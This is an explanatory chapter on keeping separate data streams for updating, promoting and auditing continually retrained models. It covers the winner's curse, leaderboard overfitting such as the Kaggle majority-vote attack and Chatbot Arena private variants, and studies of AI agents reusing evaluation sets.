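# Separate data for updating, promoting and auditing a continually updated model

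## Three uses of data in a model that keeps changing

A machine-learning model is a program that makes predictions about new cases. Its developers fit its weights, a large set of adjustable numbers, to data from past cases. Many models keep changing after release, as their developers collect more cases, fit new versions and replace the old ones.

A continually updated model needs data for three jobs. Developers use data to build the next version, whoever controls release uses it to decide whether that version should replace the one in service, and somebody outside both groups uses it to check how those decisions turned out. Each job needs separate data because a version tends to score too well on cases that helped to build or choose it. Labelled cases are scarce and costly, however, which makes it tempting to use the same ones for all three jobs.

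### Why models change after release

The most common reason to update a model is *drift*, which happens when the cases it is used on stop resembling those it was developed on, or when the same inputs come to predict different outcomes. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) lists ordinary causes in hospitals, such as a new mix of patients or a new treatment guideline. COVID-19 was a more unusual cause. An algorithm that identified emergency patients at high risk of admission relied on their breathing rate and how they had arrived. The pandemic changed both, and the algorithm's performance dropped.

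It is less clear how often this happens. A statement by five radiology societies, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, tells users to expect any "locked" model, meaning one that nobody updates, to decline. *High Time for Pathology AI* calls decline a risk, not a certainty, but cites a study by Vela and colleagues that found it in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset. Those combinations came from several fields, so the figure doesn't estimate how many hospital tools will decline.

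Developers also update a model because more data can make it better than it ever was, or because users have found a fault. *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes another reason for updating large language models. Companies that tune a general model to a field such as law or medicine must tune again when they move to a new version of the general model.

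Feng and colleagues warn that an update may also lower performance, and that retraining on recent data alone can overwrite what a model learned earlier. Not every error calls for an update. If the maker of a blood-pressure forecaster promises to come within 5 mmHg of the true value 95% of the time, a miss in the remaining 5% is ordinary variation. In 2022 the same group wrote that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required makers to leave approved algorithms unchanged. The agency has since issued final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), on getting planned changes authorised in advance.

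### One update, from proposal to rollback

Alenezi (2026), in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, describes the usual update cycle, which starts on a scheduled date or with a drift alarm. The alarm shows only that the data have changed. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (2026) stresses, for systems that detect network attacks, that whether a new model would do better is a separate question.

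The developers then fit new versions to recent data, usually several with different settings. They compare these versions on *tuning data* and choose the best one. Then they freeze it, which means nobody may change its weights, its alarm threshold or the way it prepares its inputs. The frozen version is the *candidate*, and the version in service is the *incumbent*. Some engineers call them the challenger and the champion.

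Even freezing a model for testing can go wrong. *Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer* (2026) describes a test run in which an automatic file migration changed the models' weights halfway through. The remedy was to record which weights produced each response and discard runs in which the weights had changed. A model that learns continuously gives testers no fixed version to evaluate. This is one argument for periodic updates, each made after a full evaluation, which *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* prefers to continuous ones.

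Next comes the *gate*, a test together with a rule, fixed in advance, for deciding on the result. Alenezi defines a sound gate by its chance of accepting a version that ought to fail:

$$\Pr[\text{accept} \mid \text{version not acceptable}] \le \delta,$$

where δ is a small number that the organisation declares beforehand. The definition speaks of chance because testers only ever see a sample of cases.

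Gates vary widely in their requirements. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026), one kind of revision must cut the average error by more than 0.01 and turn no more than 5% of correct answers into wrong ones, among other conditions. In *Train Often, Deploy Selectively* (2026), on forecasting crypto markets, the candidate runs alongside the incumbent and cannot be deployed until outcomes later than its training data have come in. Other gates require only that the candidate be about as good as the incumbent. Repeatedly accepting slightly worse models can lower quality over time, a problem that *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) calls bio-creep.

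If the candidate passes, it becomes the new incumbent, a step called *promotion*. If it fails, the incumbent stays. *Validation-Gated Multi-Agent Governance for Online Adaptation of Thermal-Hydraulic Surrogate Models* (2026) counts failed promotions among the expected safety outcomes. Many teams take precautions around this step. In a shadow deployment, they log the candidate's outputs on live cases without using them, and in a canary release, they give it a small share of the traffic. Afterwards, they monitor the new version and roll back to the old one if it performs worse than expected.

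Rollback is a poor substitute for a gate. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers deliberately spoiled twelve updates to a robot system. Without a gate, the bad versions went into service and reduced the robot's reward by 14.5% on average. Performance recovered after roughly one more round of training in eleven cases, but in the twelfth it did not return to its old level during the observation period. The gate they tested compared the candidate and current versions on 30 fresh episodes each. The researchers had made the damage large enough that the gate was almost bound to catch it, so its rejections prove little, but the loss without a gate is informative. Rollback also cannot help a patient whose alarm has already failed to sound, because, as Lonkar (2026) points out in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous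 AI Agents*, it restores a configuration but cannot reverse what the system has already done in the world.

### The three streams

The *adaptation stream* is all the data that developers use to improve the model by building new versions. It includes tuning data, because using them to pick the best of six trained versions is a way of improving the model, even though it looks like a test.

The *validation stream* plays no part in development. The promotion testers use it only to decide whether a candidate may replace the incumbent. They don't use it to pick the best of several versions or to work out how to fix a weak one.

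The *audit stream* belongs to people who neither build the model nor run the gate. They use it to judge whether the promotion process can be trusted, by checking whether the versions that passed did as well in service as the gate results had suggested, and how any problems got through. They need records as well as cases, and Jiang and colleagues want logs of what changed, when, why and who approved it. The reason for a separate holder is conflict of interest. Feng and colleagues expect a vendor to help design the monitoring of its own product, but want an independent body to carry it out. Such auditing is still new in practice. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) report in *State of the AI* that their team at the Mayo Clinic had released 17 algorithms into radiology practice and had only recently turned more attention to monitoring them, with few published accounts to learn from.

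All three are streams because new cases keep arriving in each. A fixed test set of past patients goes out of date, and O'Reilly's *Continual Learning and Test in Production*, a textbook chapter, warns that such a set is not enough for a model retrained to follow a changing world.

The word *validation* can mean either tuning a model or testing the finished one. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2020), in *Inconsistency in the use of the term “validation”*, examined 201 papers on deep learning for medical images that used the word. It meant tuning in 118 of them (58.7%), testing the finished algorithm in 74 (36.8%), and both in 9. Tuning is the standard meaning in machine learning and agrees with Ripley's definitions, which *Data mining in clinical big data* repeats: a training set is for fitting the weights, a validation set is for tuning the architecture, and a test set is only for assessing the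 finished classifier. Physicians and the FDA use the word for testing the finished product, and the FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) asks makers not to use it for tuning. Readers may therefore mistake tuning scores for scores on outside patients, which tend to be lower, often by a lot.

Here "validation" always means the promotion test. Lonkar also uses different labels. He compares designs on his "validation partition" during development and tests the frozen candidate on his "audit partition", so the audit partition is what we call a validation stream.

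### An invented example: the hospital alarm

This example uses an imaginary hospital and made-up figures. The hospital's wards use an alarm model that reads pulse, blood pressure, breathing rate and laboratory results, and alerts a nurse if it predicts that the patient will deteriorate within twelve hours. The hospital retrains the model every month.

Each month reviewers label 1,600 new cases, one per patient, by reading the notes and recording whether the patient deteriorated. They choose cases so that about half are deteriorations, because the model is scored here by the share of cases it gets right. Deterioration is far rarer on a real ward, so a model that never raised an alarm would score very well there. If a nurse responds to an alarm and the patient stays well, the alarm can look mistaken, a problem that Feng and colleagues describe for a similar imaginary system. This example assumes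 that reviewers can tell from the notes whether the alarm was false or the nurse's response prevented a deterioration.

A clerk outside the development team randomly assigns each month's cases, giving 1,000 to the developers, 400 to the promotion testers, and 200 to the hospital's quality office, which reports to neither group.

| | January | February |
|---|---|---|
| Version in service | Version 1 | Version 2 |
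| Adaptation stream | 1,000 new cases: 800 for fitting, 200 for tuning | 2,400 cases: 1,000 new, 1,000 from January's adaptation stream, 400 from January's finished promotion test |
| Validation stream | 400 new cases | 400 new cases |
| Cases right in the promotion test | Candidate 340, version 1 320 | Candidate 338, version 2 334 |
| Audit stream | 200 new cases | 200 new cases |
| Decision at the end of the month | Promote; the candidate becomes version 2 | Keep version 2 |

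In January the developers fit six versions to their 800 fitting cases, compare them on the 200 tuning cases and freeze the best. The testers run this candidate and version 1 on the same 400 validation cases, and the candidate performs better. Once the testers have decided, they give those 400 cases to the developers, who use them in February along with the new ones. Cases can move only from the testers to the developers, because a case used to fit a version can no longer test it. The quality office keeps all its cases, using those from January to measure how version 1 was doing before the change and those from February to measure how version 2 does in service.

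### Sampling error, independence and tests

Version 2 got 85% of cases right in January's promotion test and 83.5% in February's. The model was the same, and the patients need not have changed in kind either. A sample is a small part of all the patients the alarm will ever meet, and by luck one sample has a few more hard cases than another. This is *sampling error*. If the model's true accuracy is $p$ and the sample has $n$ cases, the typical size of the error, called the standard error, is

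$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With a true accuracy of 80% and 400 cases, the standard error is 2 percentage points, and about 95% of such samples give a score between 76% and 84%. With the quality office's 200 cases, the standard error is 2.8 points. Halving it requires four times as many cases.

The formula assumes *independence*. The cases must be independent of one another. Ten readings from one patient on one afternoon carry much less information than readings from ten patients, so the hospital takes one case from each patient. The sample must also be independent of the model, meaning that nothing about the cases influenced how the developers built or chose it. The average score over many such samples would equal the true accuracy. If the developers had used the 400 cases, the formula would still give 2 points, but the score would be biased upward by an amount that the formula does not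 measure.

A *hypothesis test* is a way to check whether luck alone could explain a difference. On 348 of January's 400 validation cases, both versions were right or both were wrong, so those cases don't show which is better. On the other 52, only one version was right: the candidate on 36 and version 1 on 16. The *null hypothesis* is that the two versions are equally good, in which case each of the 52 cases is like a fair coin toss. A fair coin gives 36 or more heads in 52 tosses about 0.4% of the time, and this probability is the *p-value*. The hospital had decided beforehand to promote whenever the p-value was below 5%, so the candidate passed. In February, the new candidate alone was right on 24 cases and version 2 alone on 20. A fair coin gives 24 or more heads in 44 tosses about one time in three, so the testers kept version 2.

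Such a gate can approve a candidate it should reject or reject one it should approve. A *false approval* is the promotion of a candidate that does not meet the standard, which here is being better than the incumbent. The 5% threshold limits false approvals, so that of a hundred candidates only as good as the incumbent, at most about five would pass. Rejecting a real improvement is common with 400 cases. If a candidate is truly two points better and the versions differ on about 44 cases, the gate rejects it roughly two times in three. So February's result does not show that the candidate was no better than the incumbent. A test's *power* is its ability to detect a real improvement, and it grows with the number of cases.

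A small p-value is also easy to overrate, because it does not measure how large an improvement is. *AI and Machine Learning Terminology in Medicine, Psychology, and Social Sciences* (Cao, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) makes a related point about comparing patients with healthy people. More observations make a difference between the averages more certain, but they don't make it easier to tell which group a given person belongs to. The 5% is also the share of inadequate candidates that pass the gate, not the share of promotions that are mistakes. Suppose that 80 of 100 candidates are only as good as the incumbent and 20 are better. The gate passes 4 of the 80 and, if its power is 80%, 16 of the 20. One in five promotions is then a mistake, even though the gate has worked as designed.

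## Why the data that chose a candidate cannot also grade it

In the hospital example, the developers froze one of six versions because it scored high on the 200 tuning cases. That selection alone makes the score too high on average, so it cannot replace a test on the 400 validation cases.

### How picking the highest score creates a bias

The score $S_k$ of candidate $k$ is its true accuracy $q_k$ plus a sampling error $e_k$:

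$$S_k = q_k + e_k.$$

The error in a candidate's score averages zero over many samples if someone names the candidate before seeing any scores. But picking the highest scorer favours luck as well as quality, so the winner's score is too high on average. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*.

The winner's score tends to overstate its true accuracy, whatever the quality of the candidates. The highest score is never lower than the score of the truly best candidate, and that candidate's score averages out to its true accuracy. So the winning score is, on average, at least as high as the best candidate's accuracy, while the winner's own accuracy can't be higher than that and is sometimes lower. This bias disappears only when luck has no influence on which candidate wins, for instance because one is far ahead.

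Grading a candidate on the data used to choose it can overstate its performance, even if the developers fitted every candidate on other data and looked at the scores only once. *Overfitting to Predictors and External Validation*, a textbook chapter, compares this practice to testing a model on its own training set, since the same data both guide the selection and measure the result.

### Twenty equally good candidates

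Suppose that developers score 20 candidates on 1,000 cases, and that each candidate has a true accuracy of 80%. Assume for now that their errors are independent. The standard error of each score is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 1000} \approx 0.0126$, or about 1.26 percentage points. The scores approximately follow a normal distribution, and the highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean. The best score should therefore be near 80 + 1.87 × 1.26 = 82.4%, even though every candidate's true accuracy is 80%.

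Now suppose that the gate asks for 82%. That is 1.58 standard errors above the truth, and a single candidate gets that far by luck about 5.7% of the time. The chance that at least one of the 20 does so is

$$1 - (1 - 0.057)^{20} \approx 0.69.$$

The gate would wrongly pass a single candidate about once in 18 attempts, but it would wrongly pass the best of 20 about two times in three. (An exact count of whole cases, without the bell curve, puts the second figure at about 71%.)

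Testing the winner once on 1,000 new cases removes the bias, because its luck on the first test doesn't carry over. Its expected score is 80% again, and its chance of reaching 82% is back to 5.7%. The testers don't need to retest the other 19. But if the winner fails and the developers test the runner-up on the same new cases, they are again using the same data to choose a candidate and to grade it.

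The same arithmetic applies to the hospital's tuning scores. If all six versions had a true accuracy of 80%, the best of their scores on 200 cases would still have averaged about 83.6%.

### What makes the bias larger or smaller

The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of candidates and test set sizes. Each cell shows the expected best score and, in brackets, the chance that at least one candidate reaches 82%. All candidates have a true accuracy of 80%.

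| Candidates | 250 cases | 1,000 cases | 4,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% (21%) | 80.0% (5.7%) | 80.0% (0.1%) |
| 5 | 82.9% (70%) | 81.5% (25%) | 80.7% (0.4%) |
| 20 | 84.7% (99%) | 82.4% (69%) | 81.2% (1.6%) |
| 100 | 86.3% (over 99%) | 83.2% (over 99%) | 81.6% (7.5%) |

The bias grows slowly with the number of candidates. With 1,000 cases, going from 20 to 100 candidates adds only 0.8 points. The bias halves when the number of cases quadruples, as the standard error does.

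Real candidates rarely have independent errors, because developers score them on the same cases and a sample full of hard patients lowers every score. This shared error doesn't affect which candidate scores highest, so it doesn't add to the selection bias. If the correlation between any two scores is $\rho$, the bias is $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ times what it would be with independent errors, and it falls to zero if the candidates answer every case identically. With a correlation of 0.75, the 20 candidates' best score averages 81.2% instead of 82.4%, and the chance that one of them reaches 82% drops from 69% to about 24%.

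Real differences in quality also reduce the bias, since they leave less for luck to decide. Let the candidates' true accuracies vary around their average with a standard deviation of $\tau$, let $\sigma$ be the standard error of a score, and let $m$ be the 1.87 that belongs to 20 candidates. Then the winner's score exceeds its true accuracy by an average of

$$\frac{m\,\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}}.$$

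When candidates are scored on 1,000 cases and their true accuracies typically lie about one point from 80%, the winning score averages 83.0%, while the winner's true accuracy averages 81.2%. If the true accuracies typically lie about three points from 80% instead, the winning score overstates the winner's true accuracy by about 0.9 points rather than 1.9.

In the one-point case, selection gave the developers a model 1.2 points better than a random pick, although the truly best of the 20 would average 81.9%. Their score for the chosen model was still nearly two points too high. Much of the argument about this bias comes from confusing whether selection finds a good model with whether the winning score is accurate.

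### Cawley and Talbot's measurements

*On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010) is an early and thorough treatment of this problem in machine learning. It showed how large the bias could be but did not claim a new method. It traced the remedy to a 1974 paper and noted that Ambroise and McLachlan had found a similar bias in gene-expression studies in 2002.

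In one experiment, researchers used an artificial task for which they could compute a classifier's true error. They drew 1,000 samples of 64 cases each. On every sample, they adjusted the classifier's settings step by step to lower its *cross-validation* error, which is measured by repeatedly fitting on most of the sample and testing on the rest. On average, this error fell throughout the adjustments. The true error fell for the first 30 to 40 steps and then rose, because the adjustments had begun to fit chance features of the sample. So besides making the chosen model's score too optimistic, selection that goes on too long on a small sample can produce a worse model than stopping earlier would have.

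Cawley and Talbot then estimated a classifier's error on 13 standard data sets in two ways. In the first, they tuned the settings once on all the data and only then split the data for testing, a shortcut they had seen in published studies. In the second, they tuned the settings again for each split, without using its test cases. The shortcut gave a lower error estimate on all 13 data sets, by 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points, even though the classifier had only two settings to tune. The largest bias, on the breast-cancer data, was several times the spread of about 0.2 points among three competing methods tested without the shortcut.

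### Best-of-many scores on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks language models by votes. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site uses these votes to calculate a score for each model. A model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64% of their contests, excluding ties. Companies can test unreleased models there under code names.

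*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh and colleagues, investigated what happens when a company tests many variants in private and publishes only one. Between January and March 2025, the researchers collected 5,864 battles and asked the unnamed models who had made them. They counted 27 private variants from Meta before its Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google. These counts rely on the models' answers, which can be wrong. According to the paper's conference abstract, the company with 27 variants then made one model public, and it ranked second. The researchers had a conflict of interest, since they ran their experiments with models from Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

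In one of those experiments, they entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model without telling the site's operators, who now call themselves Arena. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the two confidence intervals overlap and that the gap is ordinary noise. Arena is right that noise can explain the gap. If the intervals are the usual 95% ones, they imply a standard error of around 11 points, and two equal models would then differ by 12 points on average. But a company that keeps the higher of two such scores gains about 6 points on average from this noise, without improving anything.

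The larger dispute was over how much a company gains from testing many variants. Singh and colleagues simulated this and reported two different results, a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in a summary box and about 50 points from 20 variants in the body. Arena replied that the simulation depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differed. Arena estimated the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said that even this would shrink as new votes came in.

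The critics' own mathematics puts the gain from pure luck within a few points of the operators' estimate. In an appendix, Singh and colleagues work out the case of 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each. The standard error is then 6.3 points, and a rough formula for the highest of many draws gives a gain of 17.7 points. That formula overestimates the gain for so few draws, and the more exact figure is about 14.

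The much larger figures come from variants whose true scores differ. If those scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the best of 50 variants should score about 47 points above the average. By the formula given earlier, about 43 of those points are real quality as Arena's visitors judge it, and about 4 are luck. Singh and colleagues call the whole gain selection bias and write that it persists however many votes come in. The operators' technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, rightly objects that this confuses choosing a better model with being lucky, and that helping people find the best model is part of a benchmark's job.

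The reply is less convincing when it argues that luck has only a small effect. *Feedback on Figure 7* assumes at least 3,000 votes per model, but Arena says that it used to publish scores after 2,000, counted from the start of private testing. With 2,000 votes, the best of 27 equally good variants would gain about 16 points by luck, enough to pass several models where scores are close together. Readers of the leaderboard could not correct for this because they did not know how many variants a company had tried. Singh and colleagues therefore want every tested variant's score to stay public and the number of variants per company to be capped.

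The operators chose fresh data instead. They first promised that if a company had tested more than 10 variants at once, they would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after release. LMArena, as the site was then called, dropped the threshold of 10 in its September 2025 policy. Under that policy, every company may test several variants, and the site marks the score of any privately tested model as preliminary until enough new votes have arrived. Arena kept that rule in its April 2026 policy. How well the rule works depends on whether the old votes still count towards the score. Averaging 2,000 new votes with 2,000 old ones halves the bias, and only a score based on the new votes alone would be free of it.

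A fresh test must also use the version that people will get. In April 2025 the site's operators said that the Llama 4 model on their leaderboard had been a variant customised to please human voters, that Meta should have made this clearer, and that they would add the publicly released version (quoted in Willison, 2025). More votes on the customised variant would have made its score more precise but would not have produced a score for the public version.

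### Is a third set a waste when only the ranking matters?

Developers who already have a fitting set and a tuning set may object to giving up cases for a third set. They may argue that they want the best model, and that an inflated score does no harm if the right candidate ranks first. More tuning cases would make that more likely.

The objection is right that holding back a third set makes the choice among candidates worse. Take the 20 candidates whose true accuracies typically lie about one point from 80%, and suppose the developers have 2,000 labelled cases. If they use all of them to choose, the winner's true accuracy averages 81.4%. If they choose on 1,000 and keep the rest for a test, it averages 81.2%, about 0.2 points lower.

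A gate, however, has to compare the winner with the incumbent, which had only one chance at a lucky score while the candidates had 20. Suppose the incumbent is also truly 80% accurate and all 21 models take the same test. Each is equally likely to come first, so one of the candidates beats the incumbent about 95% of the time (20 times in 21). A hospital that promoted whichever model came first would replace its alarm nearly every month for no benefit. Even if all 20 candidates were one percentage point less accurate than the incumbent, at least one would outscore it more than four times in five, assuming independent errors.

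A biased test can also misrank methods that had the same number of attempts, because some methods gain more from the bias than others. Cawley and Talbot examined a popular procedure that tunes a method on the first five of 100 random data splits, takes the median of each setting, and uses those medians for all 100. On the "heart" data set, two methods had almost equal error rates of 16.7% under an unbiased test. Under the popular procedure, their error rates were 16.4% and 15.7%, which made one look clearly better. Part of the distortion came from test cases that had already been used for tuning. The rest came from combining five rounds of tuning, which someone with a single sample could not do. The procedure helped most where the tuning was least reliable.

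With a statistical correction, developers can use all their data to choose a candidate. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) presents one that gives valid conclusions about a winner from the data used to select it, even when the candidates' scores are correlated. But according to *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, removing the bias will probably make estimates more variable, which makes it harder to show that the winner improves on the current default. A correction must also account for every candidate that competed, and developers who try things informally seldom keep a complete list. Testers who use fresh data don't need to know how many candidates there were.

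The data used to grade the winning candidate must include real outcomes for that candidate. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) describes a case in which analysts split their data properly but use a model to predict how well the winning option will do. Although the model is accurate on past data, it is badly wrong about the option it recommends, which turns out to have none of the predicted benefit.

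## How test results leak into later versions

Suppose the hospital had tested every month's candidate on the same 400 validation cases, instead of handing the cases to the developers and labelling new ones. In February the developers would have learned that their candidate got 338 cases right and version 2 got 334. Even without seeing any patient records, they would have known that their latest changes made little difference on those 400 patients, and they would have built March's candidate with that in mind. The 400 cases would therefore have influenced March's candidate before it was tested on them.

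*Adaptive reuse* means testing on the same data again after earlier results have influenced what the developers submit. The winner's curse arises when developers look at several scores once and pick the highest. With adaptive reuse, they also use the scores to develop the next version, so luck in one version's score can carry over into the next and add up.

### Ten changes that do nothing

Chance gains in a test score can add up even when nobody is trying to cheat. Suppose a developer tries ten small changes to the alarm, one after the other, and tests each on the same 400 cases. Each change alters the alarm's answers on a different 20 cases. On patients in general, each change corrects as many answers as it spoils, so it makes the alarm no better or worse. But among 20 particular patients, the numbers of answers corrected and spoiled will usually differ by a few. The developer keeps a change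 only if the score rises.

Each change then adds 1.76 correct answers on average, counting dropped changes as zero. After ten changes, the alarm scores about 4.4 percentage points higher on the 400 cases than it did at the start, but it is no better on new patients. If the developer had kept only the best of the ten changes, luck would have added about 1.7 points.

### The majority-vote attack

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how far this leakage can go on Kaggle, a website where teams compete to make the best predictions. Kaggle withholds the answers to the test cases, scores each submission on some of them, and shows the result on a public ranking. The paper describes an attacker who knows nothing about the problem and submits only random guesses.

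An attacker can fill in 400 answer sheets at random for a test of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, submit them all and note the scores. If a sheet scored below half, the attacker reverses every answer on it, so 480 right answers become 520. The attacker then makes a final sheet using the most common answer to each case across the 400 sheets. This final sheet scores about 69%. If the sheets also cover cases that don't count towards the public score, the final sheet gets only about 50% of those right, because the scores contained no information about them.

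The 69% comes from a tiny advantage on each sheet. A random sheet gets 500 cases right on average, with a standard deviation of 15.8, and its typical distance from 500 is 15.8 × √(2/π) = 12.6. After the reversals, then, the average sheet has 512.6 right answers, and on any one test case it is right with a probability of 51.26%. Among 400 such sheets, an average of 205 vote for the correct answer. The standard deviation of that number is 10, so the 200 votes needed for a majority lie about half a standard deviation below the average. A normal distribution has 69% of its area above that point. For $k$ sheets and $n$ cases, the same steps give

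$$\text{score of the final sheet} \approx \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{2k}{\pi n}}\right),$$

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies less than x standard deviations above its mean. Only the ratio of sheets to cases matters.

| Random sheets submitted, with 1,000 cases | Score of the final sheet on the test | On new cases |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53% | 50% |
| 100 | 60% | 50% |
| 400 | 69% | 50% |
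| 1,000 | 79% | 50% |
| 4,000 | 94% | 50% |

Blum and Hardt discard the sheets that score below half instead of reversing them, which would give about 64% with 400 sheets. In both versions the attacker needs to know only whether each sheet scored above half, so rounding the scores helps little unless it is very coarse. The attack works as long as scores are accurate to about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 cases, and Kaggle rounded to five decimal places. In a simulation with 4,000 scored cases and 8,000 others, the final sheet's public score rose far above its score on the other cases.

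The best of the 400 random sheets would have scored only about 54.7%. The attacker filled in all 400 before seeing any score, so by a standard bound there is a 95% probability that none of them scores more than 7 points away from its true accuracy. The 401st sheet's score is 19 points off because it is the only sheet that depends on earlier results.

The amount of data needed to prevent this grows quickly with the number of sheets. When $k$ is small compared with $n$, the attack inflates the score by about $\sqrt{k/n}/\pi$. To keep the inflation to 5 points, testers would need about 16,000 cases for 400 sheets and 1.6 million for 40,000 sheets. If people had fixed all the sheets in advance, 1,900 cases would be enough to score 400 sheets to within 5 points, and 2,900 for 40,000.

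### What happened on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and Kaggle

The attack is a worst case. In 2019 several groups measured the effects of years of test-set reuse in ordinary research and found far less damage. Their studies are now dated because they cover models that people submitted at a human pace, but they remain the best evidence that the attack is not typical.

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are collections of labelled images. By 2019, researchers had compared classifiers on them for almost ten years, often tuning settings on the test images. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, using the original image sources and repeating the original labelling procedures. Every classifier they tried was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14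 on ImageNet. Sampling error could explain only about one point of the drop.

They divided the drop into three parts:

$$\text{old score} - \text{new score} = \text{adaptivity gap} + \text{distribution gap} + \text{sampling error}.$$

The adaptivity gap is the amount by which reuse inflated the old score. The distribution gap is the effect of any difference in difficulty between the old and new images. Nobody can separate the two gaps using a single classifier's scores. Across classifiers, the newest dropped least, whereas they should have dropped most if reuse were to blame, because researchers had tuned them using years of earlier results. The best CIFAR-10 classifier fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a much older kind fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. Each point gained on the old test went with 1.69 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.11 on the new ImageNet images, and the ranking hardly changed.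 Recht and colleagues also recovered the old ImageNet scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of the new candidate images, which suggests that difficulty caused the drop.

This reasoning holds only if adaptation builds up over time. If reuse had inflated every classifier's score by the same amount, the inflation would look like a distribution gap.

Kaggle competitions avoid that problem because the organisers split one pool of test cases at random. Competitors see their scores on the public part throughout, and their scores on the private part decide the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al.) compared the two scores across 120 competitions and found little sign of overfitting overall. Even among the top tenth of submissions, the effect was usually under one point of accuracy.

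In one speech recognition competition, teams made 24,263 submissions, which were scored on only 3,171 public cases. By the formula above, an attacker who pooled that many scores in a yes-or-no task could reconstruct nearly 99% of the answers. Yet the best submissions scored slightly higher on the private cases than on the public ones. A large number of tests therefore causes harm only if a person or search procedure also uses the results to select submissions that scored well by chance.

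The exceptions fit the theory. Two of the accuracy competitions with large differences had very little test data. One had 90 public cases, and the other had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. In a third, the public and private parts were not a proper random split. Roelofs and colleagues also found more large differences than chance would produce, especially among the top submissions, but they modeled chance as if the submissions were unrelated, when many were closely related.

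The similarity between models is one reason reuse did so little harm. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) found that image classifiers of the time made very similar predictions. If a new model agrees with an old one on nearly every case, its score adds little information to the old score. Similar models can still differ meaningfully in accuracy, since two models that agree on 85% of cases can be up to 15 points apart. Mania and colleagues did not know whether other tasks would show the same pattern.

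Another reason, from Blum and Hardt, is that researchers who react only when a new model scores well above the previous best ignore most of the luck in the scores. The developer with the ten useless changes kept every change that raised the score, however slightly. Had the developer kept only changes that gained at least ten cases, each useless change would have had a 2% chance of surviving.

These results are more reassuring about a promotion decision when the models being compared are far apart. The original ImageNet scores ranged from 21% to 83%, and an error of one point hardly changes a ranking that wide. It matters more among the top models, whose scores were close. Only 0.4 points separated the first and fourth classifiers on the old images, and on the new ones the fourth moved up to first and the original leader fell to third. When a hospital compares a candidate model with the incumbent,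 the two usually differ by only a point or two, so an error of that size matters there too.

### Search by AI agents

AI agents can now write training code, run it, read the score and try again on their own. Early results suggested that they overfit. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, cites a 2025 study by Toledo and colleagues on agents that entered past Kaggle competitions. Picking the agents' final submissions by their scores on the real test set, instead of by the agents' own evaluation, would have raised their medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. That figure overstates the damage from reuse, because any noisy evaluation will sometimes miss the best version, and picking by test score also benefits from luck on the test set.

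Hambardzumyan and colleagues tried to separate noise from overfitting. They first let agents choose their own test splits and report their own scores in 30 past competitions. The agents placed on average at the 56.8th percentile of the human ranking after 24 hours and the 56.3rd after 72, so two more days of search gained nothing. The researchers then took scoring away from the agents, fixed one set of cases for guiding the search and another for the final choice, and hid the answers to both. With this setup, the average was the 71.8th percentile after 24 hours and the 76.0th after 72.

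This comparison changed several things at once, including who computed the score, so it cannot show which change mattered. In a more informative comparison, the researchers chose the final version by its score on the reused search cases, and it did almost as well on the real test as a version chosen using the untouched set. If the agents had been overfitting to the search cases, versions chosen this way should have done worse as the search went on, but they kept improving. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that lucky splits and faulty scoring code, rather than overfitting, caused the earlier decline. They add that overfitting may still appear as agents get more computing power.

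Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, looked for overfitting more directly. They let agents based on Claude Opus improve models on eight tasks, including image classification and language modelling, for up to several hundred rounds each. After every round, the agent saw its score on a reused set, while the researchers kept a second set hidden. The two scores stayed close throughout on all eight tasks. In another version, agents learned only whether they had beaten their own best score. They did as well as before, and on the five classification tasks the scores on the two sets differed by at most 1.9 points.

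Their explanation is that good models have short recipes. A second agent, which got the training data and a 32-token description of the first agent's method but no access to the reused set, came within 5% of the first agent's result in 38 of 41 cases. The mathematics behind this idea also applies to the majority vote. If a final model can depend on the reused set only through one of $N$ possible records of feedback, then at most $N$ different models could have come out. With probability $1-\delta$, none of them has a score that is off by more than

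$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

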